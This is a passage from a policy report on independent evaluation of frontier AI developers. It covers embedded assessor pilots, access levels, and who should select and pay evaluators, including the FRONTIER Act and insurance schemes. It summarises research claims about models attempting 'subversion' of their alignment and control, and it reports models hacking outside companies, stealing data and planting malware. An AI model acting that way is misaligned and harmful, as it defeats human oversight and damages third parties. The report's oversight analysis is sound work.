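- *Access.* Evaluators get the same systems, data and workspaces as senior employees who do comparable work, and can talk to staff one-on-one. Customers' sensitive data is an exception.

The exception for intellectual property is so broad that Anthropic could probably have justified most of its redactions under it. The time limit may therefore matter more than the list of permitted reasons, because a research method that would help a rival now will often be common knowledge in two years.

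Apollo's own proposal concerns what evaluators should do once they are inside. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) it recommends that they try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) names four, all about "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods that keep it or its successors aligned and under control:

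1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests found no tendency toward it.
3. The model never attempted it while working inside the company.
4. If the model reasoned about subversion, the company would notice.

Deciding in advance which claims to test makes it harder to obscure a bad result with mild language, because evaluators have to state whether each claim held up. It also gives them an obvious place to say they couldn't check something. But a developer and an evaluator might agree on claims that leave out the most worrying question.

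The third claim is also much harder to prove than to disprove, which would take only one clear attempt. Suppose evaluators read 10,000 randomly chosen records of the model at work and find no attempts. If 0.03% of all records contained an attempt, a sample of that size would still miss every one of them about 5% of the time (0.9997^10,000 ≈ 0.05). The evaluators could therefore be fairly confident only that the rate was below 0.03%, and ten million records could still contain nearly 3,000 attempts. The calculation also assumes that evaluators would recognise an attempt when they read one, which is why the fourth claim matters.

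### OpenAI's first embedded assessments

On September 22, OpenAI published its own seven principles for outside assessors, along with four areas it wanted them to test. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that the company wanted time to fix findings before publication. This is reasonable when a finding would help attackers, but without a firm deadline, a company could delay a report until the news was stale.

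In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Apollo has six people at the company for four months to examine its four claims, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce is reviewing the company's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.

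The fourth assessor, Goodfire, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work. Mowshowitz considered all four good choices and was glad OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but thought the arrangement fell short of the "employee level" access Altman had promised in September.

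Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states the pilot's terms unusually openly. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The table compares some of the forum's conditions with the terms Transluce and Apollo got.

| What the forum asks for | What the OpenAI pilots allow |
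|---|---|
| Access like that of senior employees | Selected models, tests and documents. Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides. |
| Candid conversations with staff | Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with an employee who approaches it without pre-approval. |
| Publication of findings and evidence | Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. |
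| Narrow, time-limited redactions | OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. |
| Direct contact with the board | Transluce gives its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can take disputes there. |

The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious of these limits. Transluce will examine at least one such model, and one of the main arguments for embedding evaluators is that dangerous behaviour may appear inside the company first. If Transluce found such behaviour in an internal model, the board's safety committee would learn the details but the public might not.

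Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way. This protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake or rumour, and Apollo may report it if OpenAI refuses to confirm something. But an employee would have trouble reporting a problem quietly, because Apollo would have to involve the company.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that the field has no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

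That last promise creates a difficulty, because Transluce will probably be writing its first report while it negotiates the next assessment. Its six weeks begin in early December, and it plans a broader assessment with deeper access in early 2027, on terms the two sides haven't settled. Transluce may well write the same report it would have written otherwise, but it is especially hard to criticise a company while seeking its agreement to more access.

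Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Apollo has similar rights. These terms are valuable and clearly improve on METR's position in 2023. They also let outsiders compare the pilots with the recommendations in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which calls for continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least every quarter. Visits of six weeks and four months are a start, but they are not yet continuous.

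### What more access lets an evaluator conclude

An evaluator can work inside an AI company, with access to thousands of documents, and still learn little about whether a model is safe. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this objection in its title and raises the question of how to ensure that results from inside AI companies are useful. Part of the answer is to state which conclusions each kind of access can support.

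The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators but doesn't define it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels that they think match the Code's different standards:

- At the first level, evaluators have black-box access, which means they send the model prompts and read its answers, and they get minimal background information. If they obtain working instructions for something dangerous, they have shown that the model can provide them. If they fail, the model may still be able to, and they may just have asked badly.
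- The second level gives evaluators grey-box access, with a partial view of how the model works and substantial information about it. A failure to find a dangerous ability then means more, because evaluators have better ways to look for it and can rule out some innocent explanations.
- White-box access, at the third level, opens up the model's internal workings and comes with comprehensive information. Evaluators can look for abilities that the model doesn't show in its answers. This gives the best grounds for saying that an ability is absent, though it doesn't prove it, since nobody can yet fully read a large model's internals.

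Charnock and colleagues treat time separately from access to the model and information about it. Apollo's three days with Astra show why. Reading the model's reasoning for two days was better than not reading it at all, but it wasn't enough for Apollo to reach a conclusion.

These levels describe what evaluators can see of a model, unlike Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit of a company can justify.

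| Level | Can anyone do it yet? | What an auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Yes, it is the best of current practice | Mainly whether a particular system has certain properties, provided the company's information is accurate |
| AAL-2 | Yes, as a near-term goal for the leading companies | How well the company manages its risks more broadly, with less reliance on its own statements |
| AAL-3 | No | The same for the full range of relevant systems and processes, with fewer assumptions still |
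| AAL-4 | No | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI. OpenAI's pilots look closer to AAL-1 than to AAL-2. Each covers a narrow subject, and OpenAI controls much of what the assessors see. They can still be useful, but a favorable report from one of them wouldn't justify saying that an independent auditor had found OpenAI safe.

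Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can also become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its models. They want each audit to state the conditions under which it stops being valid, but an evaluator who leaves after six weeks can't easily tell when those conditions have been met.

### Subpoenas and dismissals

Companies can still put pressure on raters who don't depend on them for access. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofits that had criticised it, including the Future of Life Institute and Encode. NBC News counted at least seven. OpenAI was then fighting Elon Musk's lawsuit to stop it from restructuring.

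Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that the subpoena demanded private messages about a California AI safety bill, and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate critics. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had supported Musk's side in court and that the company wanted to know who was funding it. Some OpenAI staff were uneasy too, including Joshua Achiam, who led its work on "mission alignment" and wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

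OpenAI had an ordinary legal reason to ask about Musk's money, particularly from the institute, which he gave $10 million in 2015. Messages about a state bill are harder to connect to the lawsuit. The institute also publishes the AI Safety Index, which grades OpenAI, and Encode's founder is one of the index's reviewers. No public evidence shows that the grades prompted the subpoenas, and the institute has continued to grade OpenAI. But answering a subpoena takes lawyers and money whatever the motive, and a rater with three employees might decide that grading a large company isn't worth the risk.

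Employees have more to lose than outside evaluators. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its technical contact for the two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Kelvin Chan of the Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak wrote that he was told he had been fired for how he communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The researchers' letter said Balesni had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

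Both sides could be partly right. Someone could tell an evaluator more than the rules allowed because they thought an honest investigation required it. OpenAI hasn't specified what the researchers did wrong, so outsiders can't judge whether the dismissals were fair.

The effect on other employees doesn't depend much on who is right. If people at OpenAI believe that a colleague lost his job over how he spoke to METR, and don't know what he did wrong, many will tell the new assessors as little as they can. The three researchers said they feared that communications about their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI could make staff less afraid to speak, without discussing anyone's case, by publishing clear rules on what they may tell an evaluator.

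### Terms that would protect an unfavourable finding

The right to disclose obstruction is the easiest protection to get, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both agreed to versions of it. Every access agreement could let the evaluator say what it asked to see, what the company refused or redacted, and how much this weakened the conclusions. A company could still hide the details of a bad finding, but it couldn't present a heavily redacted report as complete. The right should also cover evaluations that the company stops early or vetoes.

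Evaluators who want to be invited back may soften their reports. To reduce that pressure, they need access for a fixed and fairly long period, perhaps two years, which a company could end early only for a stated reason, such as a security breach. Someone outside the company should decide whether the reason was genuine. An evaluator with eighteen months left on its agreement can then publish a harsh report and keep working, as long as its funding also continues. It may still worry about renewal as the agreement nears its end.

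Disputes over redactions also need an outside judge. Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's safety committee. The committee is meant to be independent of management, but it is part of the organisation whose reputation is at stake. A neutral expert, bound by the same confidentiality rules, could read the disputed passage and decide whether publishing it would expose a trade secret or help an attacker. When the company needs time to fix a problem, evaluators would do well to copy security researchers, who often give a software maker 90 days and then publish whether or not the fix is ready.

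Employees should be able to speak privately to an embedded evaluator about anything within the scope of the assessment, without asking a manager first. The company could still discipline someone who passed the same information to a rival or a newspaper. Evaluators also need legal protection. Brundage and colleagues propose "safe harbors", which are laws or company promises that shield good-faith auditing from legal action as long as the auditor follows accepted practice. These would protect an honest report that embarrassed a company but not the careless release of its secrets. They also suggest giving full reports to regulators in some cases, so that regulators could act on findings too sensitive to publish.

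Companies have little reason to accept all of these terms voluntarily. OpenAI agreed to some of them when public attention was intense, and it could offer less next year. Other developers are further behind, and four of them didn't answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. If access stays voluntary, stricter terms could lead the companies most in need of inspection to refuse it. A legal duty to host evaluators, like the one in the proposed FRONTIER Act, would stop the companies it covered from refusing, but they could still look for the friendliest evaluator unless someone else made the choice.

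## Who should choose and pay the evaluators?

The Federation of American Scientists points out in *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) that AI safety claims still rest on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they selected. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) reports that in late September both companies were building their own audit systems and choosing the outsiders who would take part.

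There are at least eight ways to arrange this, and they differ mainly in who holds power over the evaluator.

| Design | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays | Who can dismiss it | Who checks its work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's choice | The developer | The developer, or donors | The developer | Usually nobody |
| Philanthropy | Donors decide which evaluators exist; developers decide which to admit | Donors | Donors, by ending grants | Other researchers, informally |
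| Pooled industry fund | The fund's managers | Developers, through the fund | The fund's managers | The fund's managers |
| Licensed, competing verifiers | The developer, from a government list | The developer | The developer, by switching; the government, by revoking a licence | The licensing office |
| Federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Developers that opt in, through fees | The clearinghouse | The clearinghouse, under government oversight |
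| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premium | The insurer | The insurer, which loses money on bad estimates |
| Industry standards body | The body | Member companies | The body | A government regulator, if the law appoints one |
| Direct government evaluation | The government | Taxpayers | Ministers or the president | Legislators and courts |

### Developers and donors

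Letting developers choose their evaluators has some practical advantages. A developer can move quickly, and it will share secrets more readily with people it trusts. Where no law compels access, most evaluators can get it only if a developer invites them. But a developer that admits four evaluators one year can invite back only the three it liked best the next year, without explaining why. The public would still see three respected organisations at work and might not notice that the developer had dropped the toughest one.

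When philanthropy funds an evaluator, the developer doesn't control the evaluator's pay. But the funding doesn't give the evaluator a right to access the developer's models, so METR still needs AI companies' permission even though it can refuse their money. Financial power also shifts to the donors, and an evaluator with two large donors may be as reluctant to upset them as another evaluator would be to upset a client.

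### A common fund or a clearinghouse

Tech Policy Press published a plan for AI companies to pay into one fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for companies spending between $19 billion and $100 billion. Large American companies pay their financial auditors similar amounts. An independent non-profit would run the fund, set minimum qualifications, rotate assessors between companies and give them a protected way to report interference.

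Under this plan, no single company could reward a lenient assessor, because it wouldn't know which assessor it would get next and wouldn't pay them directly. The companies could still pressure the fund together. If five companies paid equal shares and one left in protest at a harsh report, the fund would lose a fifth of its income. Its managers might then avoid assessors who upset several members.

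Capital spending is also an awkward basis for the contributions, because a company that rents computing power may spend heavily on AI but record little capital spending. The fund could instead measure a developer's size as the proposed federal FRONTIER Act does, by its spending on AI development, whether the company treats this as capital spending or a running cost. Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie, who wrote the plan, were fellows at the Future of Life Institute and SaferAI, which might one day apply to such a fund.

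The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, help new ones start up and assign them to audits. Companies that opted in would pay for the system through fees. This proposal comes closest to the experiment in Gujarat, where random assignment, central payment and repeat checks together made pollution auditors much more honest.

The scheme's weak point is that it is opt-in, so a company that expects a bad report can stay out. The companies that stay out may be the ones that most need an audit. To discourage refusal, the government could make joining a condition of selling AI to public agencies. It would still have to decide what happens when a company objects to its assigned auditor. Some objections would be reasonable, such as when a rival owns part of the auditor. For each assignment, a company could be allowed one objection without giving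 a reason and have to justify any others, much as lawyers do with jurors.

The Federation also argues that two Supreme Court cases have made federal agencies less independent: *Loper Bright*, which ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter*, which concerned the president's power to dismiss commissioners. It sees this as a reason for agencies to oversee private auditors rather than do the audits themselves. But a president who can pressure an agency that tests models could also pressure one that chooses the testers. Assigning accredited auditors by lottery would leave less room for such pressure than letting officials choose them.

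### Licensed verifiers that compete for business

Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, has proposed regulatory markets. The government decides what level of safety it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it, and developers must buy oversight from one of them. According to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the policy writer Dean Ball proposed a version of this idea called private governance, which the non-profit Fathom turned into model legislation. In Ball's version, according to *Liability for Misuse of Models*, developers can choose whether to seek certification, and those that get it are protected from lawsuits over what customers do with their models.

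Supporters argue that officials know less about AI than the companies do and that fixed rules soon go out of date. They say competing verifiers would have a reason to keep improving their tests. Fathom adds that the government could revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field".

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, give a good example of why someone should be checking on AI labs. After OpenAI admitted that its models had hacked Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, stealing data from one and planting malware in another. Nobody had noticed at the time, and the public found out only because Anthropic decided to publish. Freedman runs Fathom, so he is arguing for his own organisation's policy, but the example doesn't depend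 on his word.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make a version of this compulsory. It would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would have to retain an independent verification organisation, or IVO, licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The process would run as follows:

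- At least every six months, the IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time.
- The developer has 14 days to say how it will fix any problems, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether those fixes are adequate.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. The Under Secretary can review redactions that federal or state attorneys general think too broad.
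- If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

These terms are far better than any that evaluators have obtained through voluntary agreements. A developer couldn't veto a report or keep it from the government, and the IVO would have to describe any limits on its access. The developer would also have to open its records and systems, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

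But the developer would still choose its IVO, and nothing in the bill's section on IVOs stops it from switching to another after a harsh report. The bill's bans on payments that depend on results, and on financial interests between assessor and developer, apply only to a separate annual compliance audit. For IVOs, the bill leaves conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary. An applicant must show "its independence from the artificial intelligence industry" to get a licence, yet that industry would pay most of its fees.

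The threat of losing its licence may not stop an IVO from being lenient to keep a client. So few companies would meet the thresholds that an IVO might have only one client, and losing that client would then cost it about as much as losing its licence. Suppose leniency adds half a percentage point to the yearly chance that the IVO loses its licence because of a disaster, and strictness adds five points to the chance that the client leaves. An IVO that cared only about money would be lenient.

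Repeat checks could reverse this. If the government had one in five assessments redone, and each repeat had a 50% chance of exposing a lenient IVO, a lenient IVO would face a 10% yearly risk of losing its licence (0.2 × 0.5), making strictness the safer choice. The bill lets the Under Secretary order extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" findings, but it doesn't require a minimum number. The Under Secretary can also tell the developer to obtain the extra assessment, which could let the developer choose the second evaluator as well.

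The bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO verified lack acceptable safeguards, even if no disaster has followed. The IVO can keep its licence by showing that it reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This rule is clever because it gives IVOs a reason to put problems on record. An IVO might respond by listing every conceivable weakness, but vague warnings wouldn't protect it, since it must also have recommended an adequate fix.

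The bill also protects IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes. There is a case for some protection, because few organisations would accept a job in which one mistake could bankrupt them. But victims could sue only for death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct, so an IVO that was merely careless would owe them nothing.

### Making insurers pay for a wrong estimate

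AI Frontiers argues for the opposite arrangement, in which the government would require AI developers to carry liability insurance. The developer would still choose its insurer, but an insurer, unlike an IVO, would lose money if it underestimated the risk. If it charged too much, it would lose customers to its rivals. It would therefore want accurate evaluations, and could hire evaluators or employ its own.

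An old precedent began with a steam boiler explosion that killed one person at a German brewery in 1865. More than 20 businessmen responded by founding an association that both inspected and insured boilers. Tech Policy Press traces Germany's TÜV inspection companies back to that association.

An insurer might also pay for safety work that no single developer would fund. LawAI, a legal research institute, compares AI safety to fire safety. A fire-resistant house also protects its neighbours, but its owner has little reason to pay for that part of the benefit, while a company insuring the whole street does. In the same way, an insurer covering several AI developers could profit from paying for better tests that all of them could use.

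The argument works well only for losses the insurer would actually have to pay. Suppose the law requires a policy that pays up to $10 billion, and a developer faces two risks each year: a 1% chance of an accident costing $1 billion and a 0.1% chance of one costing $1 trillion. The average yearly harm is:

(1% × $1 billion) + (0.1% × $1 trillion) = $10 million + $1 billion = $1.01 billion

The insurer pays for the smaller accident in full but only the first $10 billion of the larger one, so its average yearly cost is:

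(1% × $1 billion) + (0.1% × $10 billion) = $10 million + $10 million = $20 million

A premium based on this cost would reflect about 2% of the harm. Suppose a safeguard costing $50 million a year would halve the chance of the trillion-dollar accident. It would prevent an average of $500 million of harm a year but save the insurer only $5 million, so the insurer wouldn't offer a large enough discount to persuade the developer to buy the safeguard.

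The insurer in this example still has some reason to make the larger accident less likely. But it pays the same amount for a $20 billion disaster as for a $1 trillion one, so it has no reason to make the accident less severe unless the cost could fall below $10 billion.

An insurer can go bankrupt before it has paid the policy's full limit. If it could raise only $4 billion, it couldn't pay the other $6 billion of cover, and its owners would have no reason to price that part. They might even profit from selling catastrophe cover too cheaply. In the example, the chance of getting through ten years without the larger accident is about 99%, and the owners could collect premiums throughout. AI losses may also arrive together, since thousands of customers can use the same faulty model. An insurer can't spread that risk as easily as the risk of house fires.

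Several proposals would raise these limits:

- *Catastrophe bonds.* Investors put up money in advance, receive regular payments from the developer, and lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could require developers to issue a minimum amount. The cash is already there, so insolvency matters much less, but the bond covers nothing beyond its own size.
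- *Shared liability.* Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a scheme in which AI companies would bear part of the cost of one another's catastrophes. They might then insure each other, as many large American law firms do, and watch each other's safety more closely. Their combined wealth would still be the limit, and a catastrophe could reduce the value of all of them at once.
- *Government cover.* Trout (2024) proposes that developers of models above a certain size pay the government a price based on their risk, in return for cover against disasters. A government can pay far more than an insurer, but it would have to set the price without competitors to correct it, and developers would lobby for a low one.

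Trout acknowledges that governments are also "judgment-proof" against existential risks, meaning nobody could make them pay. If a disaster killed everyone, there would be no claimants and no insurer, so no premium can reflect the full loss. A rule that requires a safeguard or stops a deployment doesn't depend on anyone being able to pay afterwards.

Insurance also covers only what a court would make the insured company pay. If a law protected certified developers from lawsuits, as Ball proposes, insurers would stop charging for the protected risks and have no reason to investigate them. A legislature that wanted both insurance and protection from lawsuits would have to decide which harms each covered.

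Some insurers are reluctant to cover AI. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. Another insurer, Mosaic, told the newspaper that people saw the technology as too much of a "black box". Freedman and Hadfield think insurers lack a trusted outside assessment on which to base prices, and that licensed verifiers would provide one. If they are right, insurance can't simply replace independent evaluation, because insurers would need evaluations to set their prices.

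Compulsory insurance makes most sense for accidents of moderate size, such as break-ins by AI agents. These happen often enough to give insurers some data, and are small enough for insurers to cover. A developer with poor controls over its agents would pay a higher premium, and better controls might also prevent much worse accidents. But insurers usually keep their assessments private, so the law would have to require them to publish at least a summary. The premium alone would be a poor measure of safety, because it would also reflect the policy's terms, the chance of losing in court and the insurer's own costs.

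### An industry body

Demis Hassabis wants to model an AI standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that brokerage firms fund. FINRA writes rules, examines firms and can fine or expel them. Its power comes largely from the law, which requires most brokerage firms that deal with the public to join, and from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which must approve its rules.

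An AI body with the same legal backing could hire expert examiners, pay them from members' fees and send them to every large developer, so no developer would choose its own examiner. A voluntary body would be much weaker, because a company facing punishment could resign. Freedman and Hadfield want verifiers outside the labs, unlike a body the industry runs itself.

Even with legal backing, the largest members would know the subject better than anyone else and could shape the rules to suit themselves. They might approve expensive procedures that they already follow and smaller rivals can't afford. They might also be slow to require a safeguard that none of them has. Giving outsiders most of the board seats would help, as would letting a government agency impose a rule when the body refused to write one. But there are only a handful of large AI companies, so each would have far more influence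 over the body than one brokerage has over FINRA.

### Government evaluators

A government institute doesn't need fees from the companies, and a law could give it the right to enter. So far, American testing has been mostly voluntary. A June order from President Trump created voluntary reviews of advanced models' cyber abilities (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026). Later that month, a House committee approved a bill to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) a basis in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). OpenAI also wanted a stronger CAISI. Its June plan for federal legislation, reviewed by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), would write recent state laws into federal law and then stop states from adding their own.

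"Voluntary" may not describe the situation well. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". Without a published standard, outsiders couldn't tell whether an evaluator with that much power had blocked a dangerous model, favoured a friendly company or punished one that had quarrelled with the White House.

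The FRONTIER Act would both create and limit this power. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but a final order would need written findings and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made new findings. The company could challenge the order at a hearing and in court. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds.

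Governments struggle to match AI companies' salaries, and many want their own AI industry to grow while they regulate it. Private evaluators under public supervision would reduce both problems but not remove them, because the supervisors would still need some expertise to recognise poor work.

### What the law requires in December 2026

**European Union.** The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have independent outside evaluators test any of their models that pose systemic risks. They may skip this if the model is at least as safe as a similar one already assessed, or if they search for qualified evaluators and find none. The company still appoints the evaluators. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models in August 2026.

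California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also disclose how much outsiders took part in assessing each new frontier model. A company that used no outsiders would mainly have to disclose that. SB 813, which would have offered certified developers protection from lawsuits, failed this year, but in September the governor signed separate laws on verification organisations and a registry of evaluators.

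The final version of New York's RAISE Act follows SB 53 closely. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it imposes no duties yet.

Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in spring 2026, and by August ARI counted three states with frontier safety laws. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors say the Illinois law is closely related to California's and New York's.

Connecticut has gone further than these states in licensing verifiers. AI Frontiers reports that a law enacted there in spring lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five IVOs in a multi-year pilot. Certification by an IVO would help a company in court but not fully protect it. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the same model.

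**The proposed federal law.** The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. It has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and the House referred it to two committees on July 23 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). One sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pushed for a committee vote in September and wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

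Even if the bill passed quickly, compulsory IVO assessments could take about 18 months to start. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year to hire an IVO after the first suitable one was licensed. The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning outside audits of catastrophic risk, so a weak federal system could prevent a state from building a stronger one.

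### Combining the designs

Congress could fix the FRONTIER Act's main weakness while keeping its licences, legal right of access and reports sent straight to the government. The Under Secretary could assign IVOs by lottery from a list of those qualified for the job. The bill already charges large developers a fee to cover their registration. A similar fee could pay the IVOs, so that no developer paid its own IVO.

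Each assignment could last two or three years, long enough to learn a company's systems. The law could also require a second IVO, also not chosen by the developer, to repeat a fixed share of the work. Brundage and colleagues recommend an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that inspects American accounting firms. Such a body could run both the lottery and the repeat checks. Compulsory insurance could also cover losses that insurers can afford.

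None of this would improve the tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure. An honest evaluator with a poor test can still approve a dangerous model. A lottery would also need several capable IVOs, and at first there might be only two or three. Until there are more, it might be better to assign two to each company and publish their disagreements.

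The table rates each design as its supporters usually describe it, with the FRONTIER Act standing for licensed verifiers.

| Design | Stops developers choosing a lenient evaluator? | Stops developers cutting the pay of a harsh one? | Stops developers refusing access? | Catches careless evaluators? | Limits political interference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's choice | No | No | No | No | Mostly |
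| Philanthropy | No, where access is needed | Yes | No | Rarely | Mostly |
| Pooled industry fund | Yes | Mostly; companies could leave the fund | No, if voluntary | Partly | Mostly |
| Licensed, competing verifiers | No | No | Yes | Partly; more with regular repeat checks | Partly |
| Federal clearinghouse | Yes, for companies that join | Yes, for companies that join | No, because it is opt-in | Mostly | Partly |
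| Compulsory insurance | Mostly, for losses the insurer must pay | Mostly | Yes, if insurers insist on it | For losses the insurer must pay | Mostly |
| Industry standards body | Yes, for members | Mostly | Only if membership is compulsory | Partly | Partly |
| Direct government evaluation | Yes | Yes | Only with legal powers | Partly | No |

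## Does looking only at risk bias the scores?

An evaluator chosen by lottery and paid from a common fund would be hard for any company to influence. It could still mislead people if it looked only at danger and they wanted to know whether a product was worth having. There are three separate complaints about a risk-only mandate, and each needs different evidence:

- *Scope.* The score leaves something out. A safety grade for a medical chatbot doesn't count the illnesses it catches.
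- *Bias.* The score is wrong about the thing it claims to measure, and usually wrong in the same direction. A rater might give Cs to companies whose safeguards deserve Bs.
- *Misuse.* Readers treat the score as a verdict on the whole company or product, which the rater never gave.

Risk-only ratings leave out benefits by definition, so the complaint about their scope is correct, and the only question is how much the omission matters. Such a rating can still be unbiased, and people can misuse a rating even when it is accurate.

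### When the missing benefits matter

Suppose an official has to decide whether to allow a new model. It has a probability p of causing a harm of size H, and otherwise it brings a benefit of size B. Blocking the model brings neither. Allowing it is worthwhile, on average, when:

(1 − p) × B > p × H, which is the same as p < B ÷ (B + H)

If the benefit is 10 and the harm is 90, the limit is 10 ÷ 100, so the official should allow the model if the chance of harm is below 10%. An official who counted the benefit as zero would get a limit of zero and block every model that had any chance of causing harm.

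Leaving out benefits can also put two models in the wrong order. Say one model has a 5% chance of causing the harm and a benefit of only 2. Its limit is 2 ÷ 92, or about 2%, so the official should block it. Another has an 8% chance of the same harm and a benefit of 10, so the official should allow it. A risk-only rater would correctly report that the first model was safer, and an official who relied on that report alone would choose the model that should be blocked.

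Few people would count the benefits of AI as zero, but they may adopt a fixed limit on risk without noticing what it implies about benefits. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) quotes Stuart Russell, a reviewer for the AI Safety Index, asking for proof that companies can cut the yearly risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million. Russell takes this figure from the requirements for nuclear reactors.

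If losing control would kill all eight billion people alive, the formula gives that limit when a year of AI's benefits is worth about 80 lives. If AI saved 100,000 lives a year, the limit would be about one in 80,000. Russell could reply that extinction would also cost us every future generation, and that the real choice is between AI now and safer AI later, so only the benefits lost in the meantime should count. Both are good replies and would make the limit stricter, but they are about what is at stake, which nobody could settle by inspecting a company's safeguards.

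Benefits matter most when the risk is near the limit of what is acceptable. Russell says that the companies admit the risk could be one in ten, or even one in three. With eight billion lives at stake, a one-in-ten risk would be justified only if the benefits were worth at least about 890 million lives. Someone who believes those estimates can object without carefully studying AI's benefits.

Credit ratings also measure only risk, but this causes little trouble because investors can compare the risk with the interest a bond pays. AI products have no equivalent figure for their benefits, so people reading a safety grade have to rely mostly on the company's own claims about what those benefits are.

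The formula also needs a probability, which the AI Safety Index doesn't provide. Its letter grades describe practices such as testing, whistleblowing policies and disclosure, and nobody knows how to turn a C+ into a value of p. An official couldn't properly use the index to approve or block a model, even with perfect figures for the benefits. The index's narrow scope would do much more damage if a government required a minimum grade for release.

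### The institute's campaigns and its indicators

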